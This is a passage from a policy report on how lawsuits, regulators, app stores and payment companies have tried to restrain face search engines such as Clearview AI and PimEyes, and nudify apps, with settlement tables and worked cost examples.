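Texas's own biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue. The state sued Meta in February 2022, after the shutdown, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in May 2025, but that settlement also covered location tracking and private browsing, and Google said it did not have to change any products.

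| Settlement | Amount | Who was to receive the money |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, BIPA, 2021 | $650 million | Illinois users |
| Google, BIPA, 2022 | $100 million | People in Illinois |
| TikTok, BIPA and other laws, 2022 | $92 million | US users, with more for those in Illinois |
| Snap, BIPA, 2022 | $35 million | Illinois users |
| Meta, Texas law, 2024 | $1.4 billion | State of Texas |
| Google, Texas law and others, 2025 | $1.375 billion | State of Texas |

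The Texas settlements are the largest, but they compensated nobody directly. They can benefit people in photographs only by deterring companies, mostly ones other than Meta, which had already stopped identifying faces.

### Clearview AI and the ACLU

Clearview AI had far less money than Meta, and its business depended on the gallery that the lawsuits challenged. The first class action came within days of the New York Times exposé in January 2020. By May 2020 Clearview had apparently agreed to stop selling to private companies and to anyone in Illinois. Sophos' *Clearview AI facial recogition sued again this time by ACLU* attributes that agreement to the class action.

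The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, sued Clearview in an Illinois state court the same month, seeking a court order rather than damages. The ACLU of Illinois reported that the court refused to dismiss the case and rejected Clearview's argument that the First Amendment protected its business. Clearview had made the same argument in response to the platforms' letters.

The two sides settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its gallery, except in ways that comply with BIPA. Clearview also agreed not to serve Illinois government agencies for five years (Smalley, *Clearview AI settles class-action privacy lawsuit worth an estimated $50 million*), a restriction that should expire in May 2027.

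The settlement left the gallery in place. Clearview could keep scraping and selling to federal agencies and to police in other states, who were already its main customers. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block their faces using a form linked from *Illinois Residents*, a page by Edelson, the law firm that worked with the ACLU. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, who handled the class actions, later sympathised with people who objected to submitting a photo of their face to keep it out of the system (Biometric Update's *Clearview fights to give away 23% of facial recognition business*).

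This settlement is still the clearest success against Clearview anywhere. Shops, banks and private investigators lost access to a gallery of billions of faces. The ban can be enforced even if Clearview has no money, because it is an American company and its managers can be punished for contempt of court. But Clearview had already promised two years earlier to leave the private market. The settlement made that promise binding and permanent, which matters if the company ever runs short of government contracts and wants private customers again.

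### Paying victims with shares

The class actions also sought money, and eleven of them ended up before Judge Coleman. The plaintiffs were Americans whose faces were in Clearview's gallery, which meant nearly everyone with a picture online. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated, found that Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. If it went bankrupt, secured creditors would be paid first and the class might get nothing.

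The parties agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview. The company was valued at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The class would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold, or if a court-appointed settlement master sold the right to the payment. Until 30 September 2027, the settlement master could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the deal's approval.

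The option to take 17% of Clearview's revenue from March 2025 to September 2027 might be worth far less than the stake. If revenue were $20 million a year, that share would be about $8.6 million.

The settlement would also have paid few people. Clearview doesn't know the names of the people in its gallery, so the administrators had to find them through advertisements. They expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, or fewer than one for every 2,000 Americans. After lawyers' fees of 39.1%, a fund of $51.75 million would have paid each claimant an average of roughly $250 to $485.

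Critics objected that the deal gave victims a stake in Clearview's growth. Two of them, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with help from the consumer group Public Citizen. Attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them, arguing that the class might give up its claims for nothing and that the settlement placed no restrictions on Clearview's conduct (Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*).

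The appeal succeeded on 13 July 2026 because of how the lawyers had divided the settlement. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everybody else one. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote the opinion in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. He objected that every class representative who approved the split came from one of the favoured states, and that nobody had negotiated for the people who would get a single share, so the court could not tell whether the ratios were fair. He saw nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or with leaving out an order to stop.

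Hamilton also noted that all eight original representatives had refused the settlement and that the lead lawyers had replaced them. Some of the original representatives reportedly wanted to settle for a court order alone, or to keep fighting until Clearview went bankrupt.

Their disagreement with the lawyers shows how compensation and deterrence can conflict. Clearview could pay the class well if it thrived but almost nothing if it went bankrupt. Bankruptcy might not have ended the searches either, because creditors would have had strong reason to sell the gallery, the company's most valuable asset, to another operator.

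The case is now back with the lower court, and the parties are free to negotiate again. No new settlement has become public, and more than six years after the exposé, the class has not received any money. Clearview also faces a separate lawsuit in California. Biometric Update reported in July 2025 that a jury trial was set for 1 March 2027. In Canada, an appeals court has revived a proposed class action, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine*.

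### Suing PimEyes

Five Illinois residents sued PimEyes in Madison County, Illinois, in May 2023. Madison Record's *Illinois residents allege facial image search engine violates BIPA* (2023) lists as defendants six companies (including Face Recognition Solutions, EMEA Robotics and Transaction Cloud), the two Polish founders, the current director, Giorgi Gobronidze, and up to 25 people not yet identified. The plaintiffs asked for damages and an order to stop collecting biometric data without consent.

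More than three years later, there is no public sign of a judgment or settlement and no public explanation, but several obstacles are easy to see.

A lawsuit normally cannot proceed until it has been formally delivered to the defendants, and most of these defendants are abroad. The shifting addresses that delayed the Hamburg regulator would make delivery difficult too. Victims of ClothOff, an app that makes fake nude pictures, have the same problem. According to Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, the biggest obstacle to their case is probably the location of the defendants, two of whom are in Belarus.

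The plaintiffs also have to show that PimEyes has enough ties to Illinois. Clarifai, a software company, got out of a BIPA suit over OkCupid profile pictures because its ties to the state were so weak. Its 58 sales to two Illinois customers had earned it seven cents, according to *Class Action Claims Clarifai Harvested, Built Database of OKCupid Users' Profile Pictures*. Amazon got out of another suit because its face recognition software had reached Illinois workers only through a different company, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes*.

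PimEyes could make a similar argument. It stated in its April 2023 privacy policy that it offered no services in Illinois or to Illinois residents, and that it had done everything technically possible to block data linked to them. The Cook County State's Attorney's office tested these claims later that month. It reported in its *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) that it had reached the service from a computer and a phone in Illinois and found pictures of all four residents it searched for, one of them a private citizen. The office wrote that this might violate BIPA, but its advice to residents was to opt out.

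The site later became harder to access in Illinois. WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* describes it as "not easily accessible" there, although a lawyer, Brandon Wise, still found Illinois faces in its gallery. The law therefore protects people in Illinois a little from searches by their neighbours, but anyone elsewhere can still search for them.

A plaintiff who won against PimEyes would still have to collect the damages. PimEyes could also dispute that BIPA applies, since Gobronidze told a US senator in 2025 that the company keeps no faceprints tied to identities (Biometric Update's *US senator escalates fight with PimEyes over ICE doxing*).

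### Orders to delete a model

A court or agency can also order a company to destroy the models it built from wrongly obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, did this in its 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever.

Everalbum's photo app, Ever, grouped users' pictures by the faces in them. From May 2018, users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union could choose whether to turn this feature on. It was on for everyone else, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to train face recognition software, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. It kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

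The FTC settled the case without a fine. It ordered Everalbum to delete photos from closed accounts, the embeddings of users who had not consented, and every model or algorithm developed with users' photos. The commission had previously often let companies keep software trained on data they should not have had, and Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, welcomed the change.

Deleting the model takes away what the company gained from breaking the rules, which a fine may not do. But Everalbum's business survived. It had already closed the photo app and taken the name Paravision, and it said that its newest model did not use Ever users' data. A company with money and other photos can train a replacement, so an order like this sets it back some months and perhaps makes its model less accurate. Such an order also works only if the company has kept the model to itself. If Everalbum had published its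 model for anyone to download, the order would not have bound the other people who had copies.

Lawsuits against companies further along the supply chain have mostly failed. IBM published Diversity in Faces, a dataset made from people's online photos, and Illinois residents sued several companies that had used it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all won without a trial, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. A BIPA case against FaceTec, which sells face verification software, was dropped because the software runs on customers' servers and FaceTec holds no one's data (Biometric Update's *No hearing necessary as biometric data privacy lawsuit against FaceTec dropped*). Software suppliers that never receive face data are hard to sue under a law about collecting it.

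### Suing the business that uses the tool

Legal action is often easier to bring against a company that uses face identification than against its supplier. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used the technology in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The software compared shoppers with pictures of tens of thousands of people whom staff suspected of theft or other trouble. Many of the pictures were blurry and came from security cameras and employees' phones. When the software found a match, staff followed shoppers, searched them or told them to leave. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

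Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it raised more than 900 alerts for a single picture, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. According to the FTC, false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group of residents, and Rite Aid had never properly tested the software's accuracy.

In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any models made from them, and tell the companies it had shared them with to do the same. It paid no fine, and the shoppers it had wrongly accused received nothing from the FTC's case. Rite Aid was already bankrupt and has since closed its shops.

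Rite Aid had already given up the system in 2020, after journalists reported on it, so the ban did not end any use of it. The ban's value was in warning other retailers that the FTC may hold them responsible for errors in software they buy. It is unknown how many of them changed their practices.

The Clearview class actions tried the same approach by suing the department store Macy's as a representative of all private companies that had used Clearview for security. A department store has money, lawyers and a reputation, and it cannot avoid lawsuits by moving to a country like Belize. But this kind of liability does little against a PimEyes subscriber who is stalking somebody. BIPA covers individuals as well as companies, so a victim might be able to sue the person who ran the search, but would first have to find out about the search and who ran it.

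### Does liability deter only those who can pay?

The formula at the start of this section shows why one might think so. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large platform and a 12-person offshore firm each hold face embeddings of 7 million Illinois residents, and that each has a 30% chance of losing in court. That percentage is too high for the offshore firm, which may never be served with the lawsuit. The platform has billions of dollars in American banks, while an American court could reach only $250,000 of the offshore firm's money, perhaps held by a payment company.

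| | Large platform | Offshore firm |
|---|---|---|
| Damages at $1,000 per person | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Assets within reach | More than $7 billion | $250,000 |
| Expected loss | $2.1 billion | $75,000 |
| Expected loss if damages rise to $2,000 | $4.2 billion | $75,000 |
| Yearly value of face search to the company | $100 million | $5 million |

The platform would probably drop the feature, and the firm would probably carry on. Doubling the damages would not change the firm's decision, so a legislature could not stop it by raising them.

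The example also explains why PimEyes might leave Illinois. If a quarter of the firm's $5 million in sales came from the United States, Illinois, with about 4% of the US population, would account for about $50,000. Giving up those sales to avoid an expected loss of $75,000 makes sense if leaving the state keeps the firm out of its courts. Removing every Illinois face would cost more. Meta and Everalbum also treated Illinois differently from other places, so rich and poor companies alike may make the cheap change that a law requires.

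Clearview doesn't fit the claim either. It couldn't pay, yet it gave up its private customers because it operates in New York and has to obey American courts. Jurisdiction over the company mattered more than its wealth. Neither the ACLU nor the class actions made Clearview give up its gallery, which would have ended the business.

A lawsuit against an offshore provider could reach more of its assets by including the people and companies around it. The Madison County plaintiffs tried this when they named PimEyes's director, its founders and Transaction Cloud, a payment service, as defendants. If a court held a payment service liable for the searches it helped to sell, the loss would fall on a business with many other customers to protect. No court has yet held a payment service liable in a face search case.

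## App stores: what removal from a phone's main shop achieves

An offshore provider that ignores courts may still want its app on people's phones. People usually get apps from the phone's main shop, which is Apple's App Store or Google Play. Apple and Google review apps before listing them and can remove them later. They can also close a developer's account, which removes everything that developer publishes in the shop. Both companies earn money from the apps they list, taking up to 30% of in-app purchases, as Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* notes, and they sell advertisements in the shops' search results.

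Removing an app from the store stops new downloads, but copies already on people's phones usually keep working unless the store's operator also disables them. Neither step affects the provider's website, which anyone can open in the phone's browser.

### Apple and Clearview AI

In early 2020 Clearview AI gave customers an iPhone app that had never been in the App Store. It did so through an Apple programme meant for organisations that want to put their own apps on their employees' phones. MacRumors' *Apple Disables Clearview AI's Developer Account After Violating Enterprise Certificate Rules* (2020) explains that Apple issues the organisation a certificate, and a phone with that certificate can run the app without the store. TechRadar's *Apple blocks Clearview AI facial recognition app for violating App Store policies* adds that the app was on a public web page, with a short guide to authorising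 it.

BuzzFeed News discovered this and asked Apple about it. Apple suspended the account, which stopped the iPhone app from working, and gave Clearview 14 days to respond. Ton-That told CNN (2020) that the company was working to comply. Will Strafach, who ran an iPhone security company, didn't see how it could comply, because giving the app to customers was the violation.

Apple's action was quick and needed no court, but there is no public sign that it did Clearview lasting harm. Clearview also had an Android app and desktop software, so a detective with an iPhone could run the same search at a desk. The company gave up its private customers within months, but it did so under pressure from lawsuits. Nobody has published search figures from before and after the suspension, so searches may have fallen temporarily.

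Apple's reason also had nothing to do with faces. Apple had earlier used the same rule against Facebook and Google over apps that monitored people's phone use. A face search company that distributed its app properly would not have broken that rule.

### Face search in the stores today

Neither store appears to explicitly forbid face identification. Apple's privacy rules come closest, since they bar apps that compile personal information without the person's consent, even from public databases. That describes a gallery of scraped faces well, but a provider could argue that its app only sends a photo to a server and compiles nothing.

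Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of which face search apps the two stores list, or how often they remove them. The rule may keep such apps out, or developers may get them in under harmless descriptions.

Removal from app stores would hardly affect PimEyes, because it works in a browser. It also has a financial reason to stay out of the stores, since a 30% commission on its €32.90 German subscription would cost it €9.87 a month per customer.

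The direct evidence is therefore one suspended account. The record is much longer for "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people from ordinary photos. Like face search engines, they often come from small companies abroad that sell a harmful use of widely available models, and the victim is usually not the customer. But a nudify app doesn't need a gallery, and it can pass as an ordinary photo editor more easily than a face search engine. The record is most useful as evidence of how the stores find and remove apps.

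### Three tests in 2026

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, tested both stores three times in 2026. Its researchers uploaded an AI-generated photo of a clothed woman who does not exist and asked each app to undress her or put her face on a naked body.

In January they searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and also tried apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. They found 47 apps in the App Store and 55 in Google Play that could show a woman naked or barely dressed. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. Both companies already had rules against such apps. Google's rules explicitly cover apps that "claim to undress people", even as a joke.

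Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, from April, examined how users come across these apps. The researchers typed seven search terms on new accounts and tested the first ten results for each. They found that 18 of the 46 different apps Apple returned, and 20 of Google's 49, could digitally undress a woman. Apple placed an advertisement for a nudify app at the top of three searches. When the researchers typed only "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw" ("nsfw" is slang for pornography). Apple's search suggestions led to nine nudify apps, and Google's led to two.

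The October test, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), examined which apps a child could get. The researchers set up four accounts for a 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google. They turned on parental controls for one account in each pair, which limited that account to apps rated suitable for 13 and required a parent to approve downloads and purchases. They entered 14 search terms on every account and tried the first 15 apps for each term.

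Both stores now blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", at least on these accounts. Ordinary phrases such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor" still worked, and the accounts reached 135 different apps between them. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) gives the numbers for each account:

| Account | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
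| Default settings | 61 | 47 |
| Parental controls on | 24 | 51 |

Parental controls cut the number by about 60% on Apple's store and made no useful difference on Google's. The controls depend on age ratings, which both companies base on developers' own descriptions. 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026) mentions a face-swap app rated for ages four and up, although its advertising icon showed a woman performing oral sex.

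The test assumed a cooperative parent. The researchers used the linked parent account to approve any download that the rating allowed. But they also found a fault that no parent could have caught, because the parent account received no notice when they bought paid features with gift cards. Apple said those purchases should have needed approval and that it was investigating.

The figure of 135 includes apps that could only put a woman in a bikini or lingerie, and the researchers did not say how many could produce full nudity. Apple disputed the label for some of the editing apps. The test measured which apps were available and did not measure how many teenagers use them.

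### What the big totals count

The group reported how often people had downloaded the apps and how much the apps had earned, using estimates from the analytics company AppMagic.

| Test | Apps found | Downloads | Revenue | Apple removed | Google removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 64 | 705 million | $117 million | 27 or 28 | 31 |
| April | 18 on Apple, 20 on Google | 483 million | $122 million | 15 | 7 |
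| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 25 | 6 |

The totals count every download each app has ever had, worldwide. Someone who downloaded a video editor to animate a birthday photo counts as one download, and so does someone who used it to undress a classmate. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportion of each kind of use. The October total equals about two downloads for every three people on Earth, so it must come largely from popular general-purpose apps. The October test added search terms such as "AI video generator", which probably explains most of the jump since April. The three tests searched in different ways, so they don't show whether the number of nudify apps grew.

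The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner, presents it as money that Apple and Google made. If the stores had taken the full 30% of every payment, their share would have been about $1.2 billion, and an unknown part of that would have come from harmless uses. Even so, the stores have a financial interest in keeping these apps, and they sold advertising for some of them.

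### What removal did

Most removals came after outsiders contacted Apple or Google. In January the two companies asked the researchers for their list, and each then took down a little over half of the apps found in its store. By 28 September they had removed 31 of the listings on the October list, less than a quarter of the 135 apps.

The apps removed from the store still worked on the test phones. Many such apps do little more than send the photo to a server and display the fake it returns. Removing the listing affects neither the server nor the installed app. Clearview's iPhone app, by contrast, stopped working because it relied on a certificate that Apple could cancel.

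Removal therefore works slowly. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, and each month 10% of them stop using it and 1,000 new people join. Once a store removes the app, nobody new can join, but about 5,300 people will still be using it after six months and 2,800 after a year.

Some developers changed their apps instead of losing them. The Polish company Bizo Mobile, whose dress-up app had more than 10 million downloads, strengthened its filters on Android within days of hearing from the researchers. Three apps that had produced nudes in January, DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, refused to in the spring, but would still put a woman in a bikini. It is hard to tell whether the stores or the bad publicity caused these changes, but the companies evidently wanted to keep their listings.

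The biggest company to change course was Elon Musk's xAI. Users had been making sexualised pictures of women and children with its chatbot, Grok. According to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), Apple warned xAI that it would remove Grok if this continued, and approved an update only after xAI added safeguards. Regulators in several countries were also investigating, so Apple's threat was only one reason to act. In April the Tech Transparency Project found that the Grok apps refused to undress women.

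But the model behind Grok would still do it. In the same test, the app Uncensored AI, which sent its requests to xAI, produced a topless picture straight away. Its developer said he hadn't known the model could do this, and tightened the settings. A store can put pressure on a well-known app while the same model stays available through apps that reviewers have never heard of.

### San Francisco's letters and Apple's new rule

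In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps. Such letters are not binding, although Tate (2026) describes them as an order in the headline *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple had nonetheless removed several nudify apps by the next day.

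The platforms' letters to Clearview in 2020 had no such effect. Apple has offices in California, a reputation to protect and little to lose from dropping a handful of apps, whereas Clearview would have had to give up much of its product to comply. The letters to Apple also named particular apps, which spared it the work of finding them. Officials may find an app store easier to influence than the provider they are targeting.

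Apple changed its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that Rule 1.2 now requires apps to prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also reports that, under the new rule 2.5.19, developers who show reviewers a harmless app and switch on something else after approval risk expulsion from Apple's developer programme. Rule 1.2 is milder because developers risk removal only if they fail to fix a problem after Apple notifies them, according to *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026).

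Neither change banned much that was previously allowed. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), developers who tricked reviewers already faced removal of their apps and expulsion, and Apple said in October that it had long prohibited nudification apps. A clearer rule helps honest developers know what is banned. It may also shorten arguments over apps that only make bikini pictures, but it doesn't help reviewers notice when a developer is tricking them.

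Expulsion also does little to deter developers who expect it. Apple closed 193,000 developer accounts last year, by Rijo's count, and a new one costs $99 a year. An app that charges $19.99 a week, as DreamFace does, recovers that fee in eight weekly payments after a 30% commission. But an expelled developer needs a new identity to register again, which may be harder than paying the fee.

### The apps that changed after review

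Two weeks after Apple's announcement, WIRED reported on a network built to get past review. The passages quoted in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) describe more than 400 connected domains and apps. Some coverage, including Sherman's, gives 400 as the number of apps alone, but the actual number was smaller. The apps posed as language courses, workout coaches and similar services.

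After installation, these apps sent a server the user's language, a unique identifier and some information on how the user had reached the app. The server's reply determined whether the app opened as the service it claimed to be or as a generator of explicit fakes. Bouchaud, the researcher who analysed the code, found no complete list of triggers, but one was arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms. Those advertisements showed explicit material. An Apple reviewer who opened the same app without clicking an advertisement would probably have seen a language course.

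Apple told WIRED that the apps had obeyed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers later replaced the web content they displayed. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Apple and Google have removed many of them. Tsai, a software developer, thinks that review cannot stop this kind of switch at all. He has a good point about review before listing, because many legitimate apps load their content from the web and any of them could change it overnight. But the stores could also check apps after listing, by following the advertisements as a customer would. The network sold its services through Apple Pay and Google Pay, so Apple and Google also had payment records to check.

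The speed of publication makes later checks important. The network had been active for about a year and at times released dozens of apps a week. Suppose that it publishes 24 a week and that each survives four weeks before a store finds it. Then about

24 × 4 = 96

are on sale at any time. A store that removes all 96 in one sweep will have 96 again four weeks later. If it finds each app within one week, the number stays at about 24. A count of removals, which is what companies usually announce, reveals little unless they also say how long the apps had been up.

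### Casual users and determined ones

Removal mainly affects people, most obviously teenagers, who would use an app if it were easy to find but wouldn't look much further. A 13-year-old who searches for "nudify" in either store now finds nothing, and parental controls on an iPhone cut the number of apps he finds by more than half. That should reduce use, but nobody has measured by how much.

People who already have an app keep it after it is removed from the store, and someone who wants one badly can pay by card on a website. Android also lets people install apps from outside Google Play. This is harder on iPhones, but Apple has had to allow other app shops in some places, first in the EU and Japan, and each new market gives removed apps another way to reach users. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Apple's rules now refer more broadly to "some markets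 and certain platforms".

Removal from an app store works best when the store is the only convenient way to get the service, the reviewer can see what the app really does, and the developer has other business in the store to protect. Grok's owner had a lot to protect, but the disguised network could replace anything it lost within a week. Stores also need a reason to keep checking, and so far that has come mostly from journalists, campaigners and city lawyers.

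Face search does badly on the first of these conditions, because its largest public provider already reaches everyone through the browser. Banning face search apps would still keep them from people who browse a store out of curiosity. A ban would achieve more if face search moved to camera glasses, like those in the Harvard students' demonstration, and the glasses' makers allowed software only from their own stores. The makers could then refuse face search before people got used to it.

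## Payment companies: does cutting off money work?

A face search engine that runs in a browser doesn't need an app store, but it still needs a way to collect payment. Most Western customers pay online by card, nearly always over the Visa or Mastercard network. Banks and payment companies can refuse to serve a seller on their own authority, but freezing its funds requires a formal order.

### How a card payment reaches the seller

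Suppose a subscriber buys a month of searches for €32.90. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe what happens to the money:

1. The subscriber types a card number into the seller's website.
2. The seller passes the number and the price to its own bank, called the acquiring bank. Often a payment processor, a company that runs the technical connection, does this for the seller.
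3. The acquiring bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the subscriber the card.
4. The issuing bank approves or declines the request. If it approves, it sets the money aside.
5. About a day later the issuing bank transfers the money to the acquiring bank, which credits the seller after taking a fee.

Four of the companies involved can refuse the seller, and they do it in different ways.

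| Company | How it can refuse | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank | Declines payments to a certain bank or type of shop | Affects only its own cardholders |
| Card network | Fines the acquiring bank or, as a last resort, expels it | Holds no account for the seller |
| Acquiring bank | Closes the seller's account | The seller can look for another bank |
| Payment processor | Stops serving the seller | The seller can look for another processor |

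The acquiring bank has the most reason to be careful, because customers can dispute a payment months later and the bank has to refund them if the seller has disappeared. Banks therefore treat some trades, such as online pharmacies and pornography, as high risk. An ordinary shop may pay a fee of under 2%, while a high-risk seller may pay 10% or more. The bank or processor also commonly holds back 10% of a high-risk seller's income for 90 to 180 days, and the seller can lose that money if the account closes after a complaint.

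Some processors pool many small sellers under one account. Less honest processors sell access to an account that a bank opened for a different business, so that the bank doesn't know whose payments it is handling.

### Three banks behind the spam

The best evidence that payments are a chokepoint comes from research on junk email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the link in the message to the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, and sent automated browsers to a selection that covered almost all the websites behind them. They kept the shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and sorted them into 45 sales programmes. A programme typically supplied the shop design, took the payments and shipped the goods, while independent spammers brought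 in customers for a commission.

The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, using prepaid Visa cards from an issuer that had agreed to share its records. The issuer approved 76 of the orders, and its records listed 13 acquiring banks for them. Three of these banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, measured by the volume of spam advertising them, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled over 60%.

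These shares are estimates. Levchenko and colleagues assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which their orders largely confirmed, and they counted spam messages, not sales.

The banks were a good target because spammers relied on only a few of them and could not replace them quickly. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the spammers' domain names, but a spammer could buy a new one at once for as little as a dollar. A new account with an acquiring bank took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers could not find even a middleman who would provide one in under five days. When they kept ordering from the major programmes for four more months, they found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

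Levchenko and colleagues thought that pressing the acquiring banks would be too slow, and that the goods might not be illegal where those banks operated. They proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain online purchases processed by the acquiring banks the researchers had identified. A few undercover purchases could update the list of banks faster than a seller could find a new one. US issuers had already done something similar with online gambling.

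### What happened when the accounts closed

The card networks and the owners of the copied brands targeted the acquiring banks anyway. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high risk and set stricter requirements for banks that took them on, including holding at least $100 million in equity capital. Brand owners also got a faster way to complain. They bought a fake of their own product, and the card network traced the payment to the acquiring bank and told the bank to act or face fines.

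To measure the effect, McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes over about two years. Of these, 429 succeeded, with payments going through 30 banks. The researchers also obtained the dates and targets of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account stopped being used within 30 days of the complaint.

To see what the seller did next, the researchers looked at the first order they placed with a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

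| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually drove sellers to a different bank, but hardly changed the share that stopped taking cards altogether. Moving still cost sellers money, and McCoy and colleagues write that a programme often left behind more than $1 million in held-back income.

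Results also differed between software and pharmacy accounts. No later order succeeded for 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew a complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 that didn't. For pharmacies, the share was slightly lower among accounts with a complaint. These numbers are small, and brand owners chose their targets, so accounts with and without complaints may have differed from the start.

The way one manufacturer ran its campaign plausibly explains the software result. It went after every programme selling pirated copies, then after each new account those programmes opened, until even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to accept them. Within weeks a member of a Russian-language forum reported that all the programmes selling such software had closed. This was an exaggeration, since two programmes had only stopped selling that manufacturer's products. They kept their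 banks because only the owner of a brand could complain about it.

The pharmacies were harder to shut down because there were more of them, they earned more, and no brand owner pursued them as thoroughly. They adapted in several ways:

- Some asked new customers for photo identification or a prescription, to keep out undercover buyers. One spammer said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.
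- Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, to avoid trademark complaints.
- Many described their sales to the bank as cosmetics or groceries. The share of mislabelled pharmacy payments rose from about 10% in 2010 to around 70% in the last two months of the study.

One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Sellers who lost their card accounts also tried bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues found no sign that these replaced the lost card sales, at least for software. An earlier study of one large online pharmacy found that more than 95% of its revenue came through cards.

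Evidence from other trades gives some support for cutting off payments. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that knock websites offline for a fee. He concluded that acting against their payments can limit what these services do and make it riskier for them to accept money. Google (2015) listed disrupting payments to illegal pharmacies and pirated-software shops among its academic partners' successes, but it was probably referring to the same research on spam.

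### What is known about face search

PimEyes's home page, *Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine*, offers three plans, which allow 75, 125 or unlimited searches a day. The cheapest cost €32.90 a month in Germany in October 2026. The page doesn't list any payment companies or the number of paying customers. A monthly plan cost $14.69 in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Another facial recognition firm sees money in biometric mining*. The price has roughly doubled since then, but there is no sign that payment problems caused the rise.

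PimEyes probably relied on an outside payment company in 2023, since the Illinois lawsuit of that year was also against Transaction Cloud.

FaceCheck.ID accepted only cryptocurrency in December 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition search engine claims 50K new photos of missing people*. FaceCheck.ID has not explained why. Payment processors may have refused to serve it, or it may have expected them to. It may also prefer cryptocurrency because customers cannot reverse the payments and it is harder for outsiders to learn who received them.

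No case has turned up in which a bank, card network or payment processor refused to serve a face search engine. Such refusals are usually private, so one may have gone unreported. But if card companies had cut off PimEyes for long, customers would probably have noticed.

The spam research suggests a way to test whether cutting off payments would work against PimEyes. A regulator or campaign group could buy a one-month subscription and ask the card's issuer which acquiring bank received the money. It could then send the findings against PimEyes to that bank and the card network. This would cost little more than €32.90, and nobody is known to have tried it.

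The bank might not act. In the software case, a trademark owner could point to an obvious fake. A person whose face is in a gallery has rights under data protection law, but the card networks built their fast complaint process for brands. The bank also has less reason to close the account after the Hamburg authority's information letter, which ordered nothing, than it would after a formal decision.

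If the bank did act, the loss could be considerable. Suppose that PimEyes has 10,000 subscribers paying €329,000 a month in total, and that its bank holds back 10% for 180 days. The company would have about

0.10 × €329,000 × 6 = €197,400

in the bank's hands when the account closed. Two weeks without any payments would cost it up to another €154,000. A subscription business also needs to charge its customers again every month, so it might have to ask them all for their card details again, and some would not bother. A rival that already takes only cryptocurrency would lose nothing.

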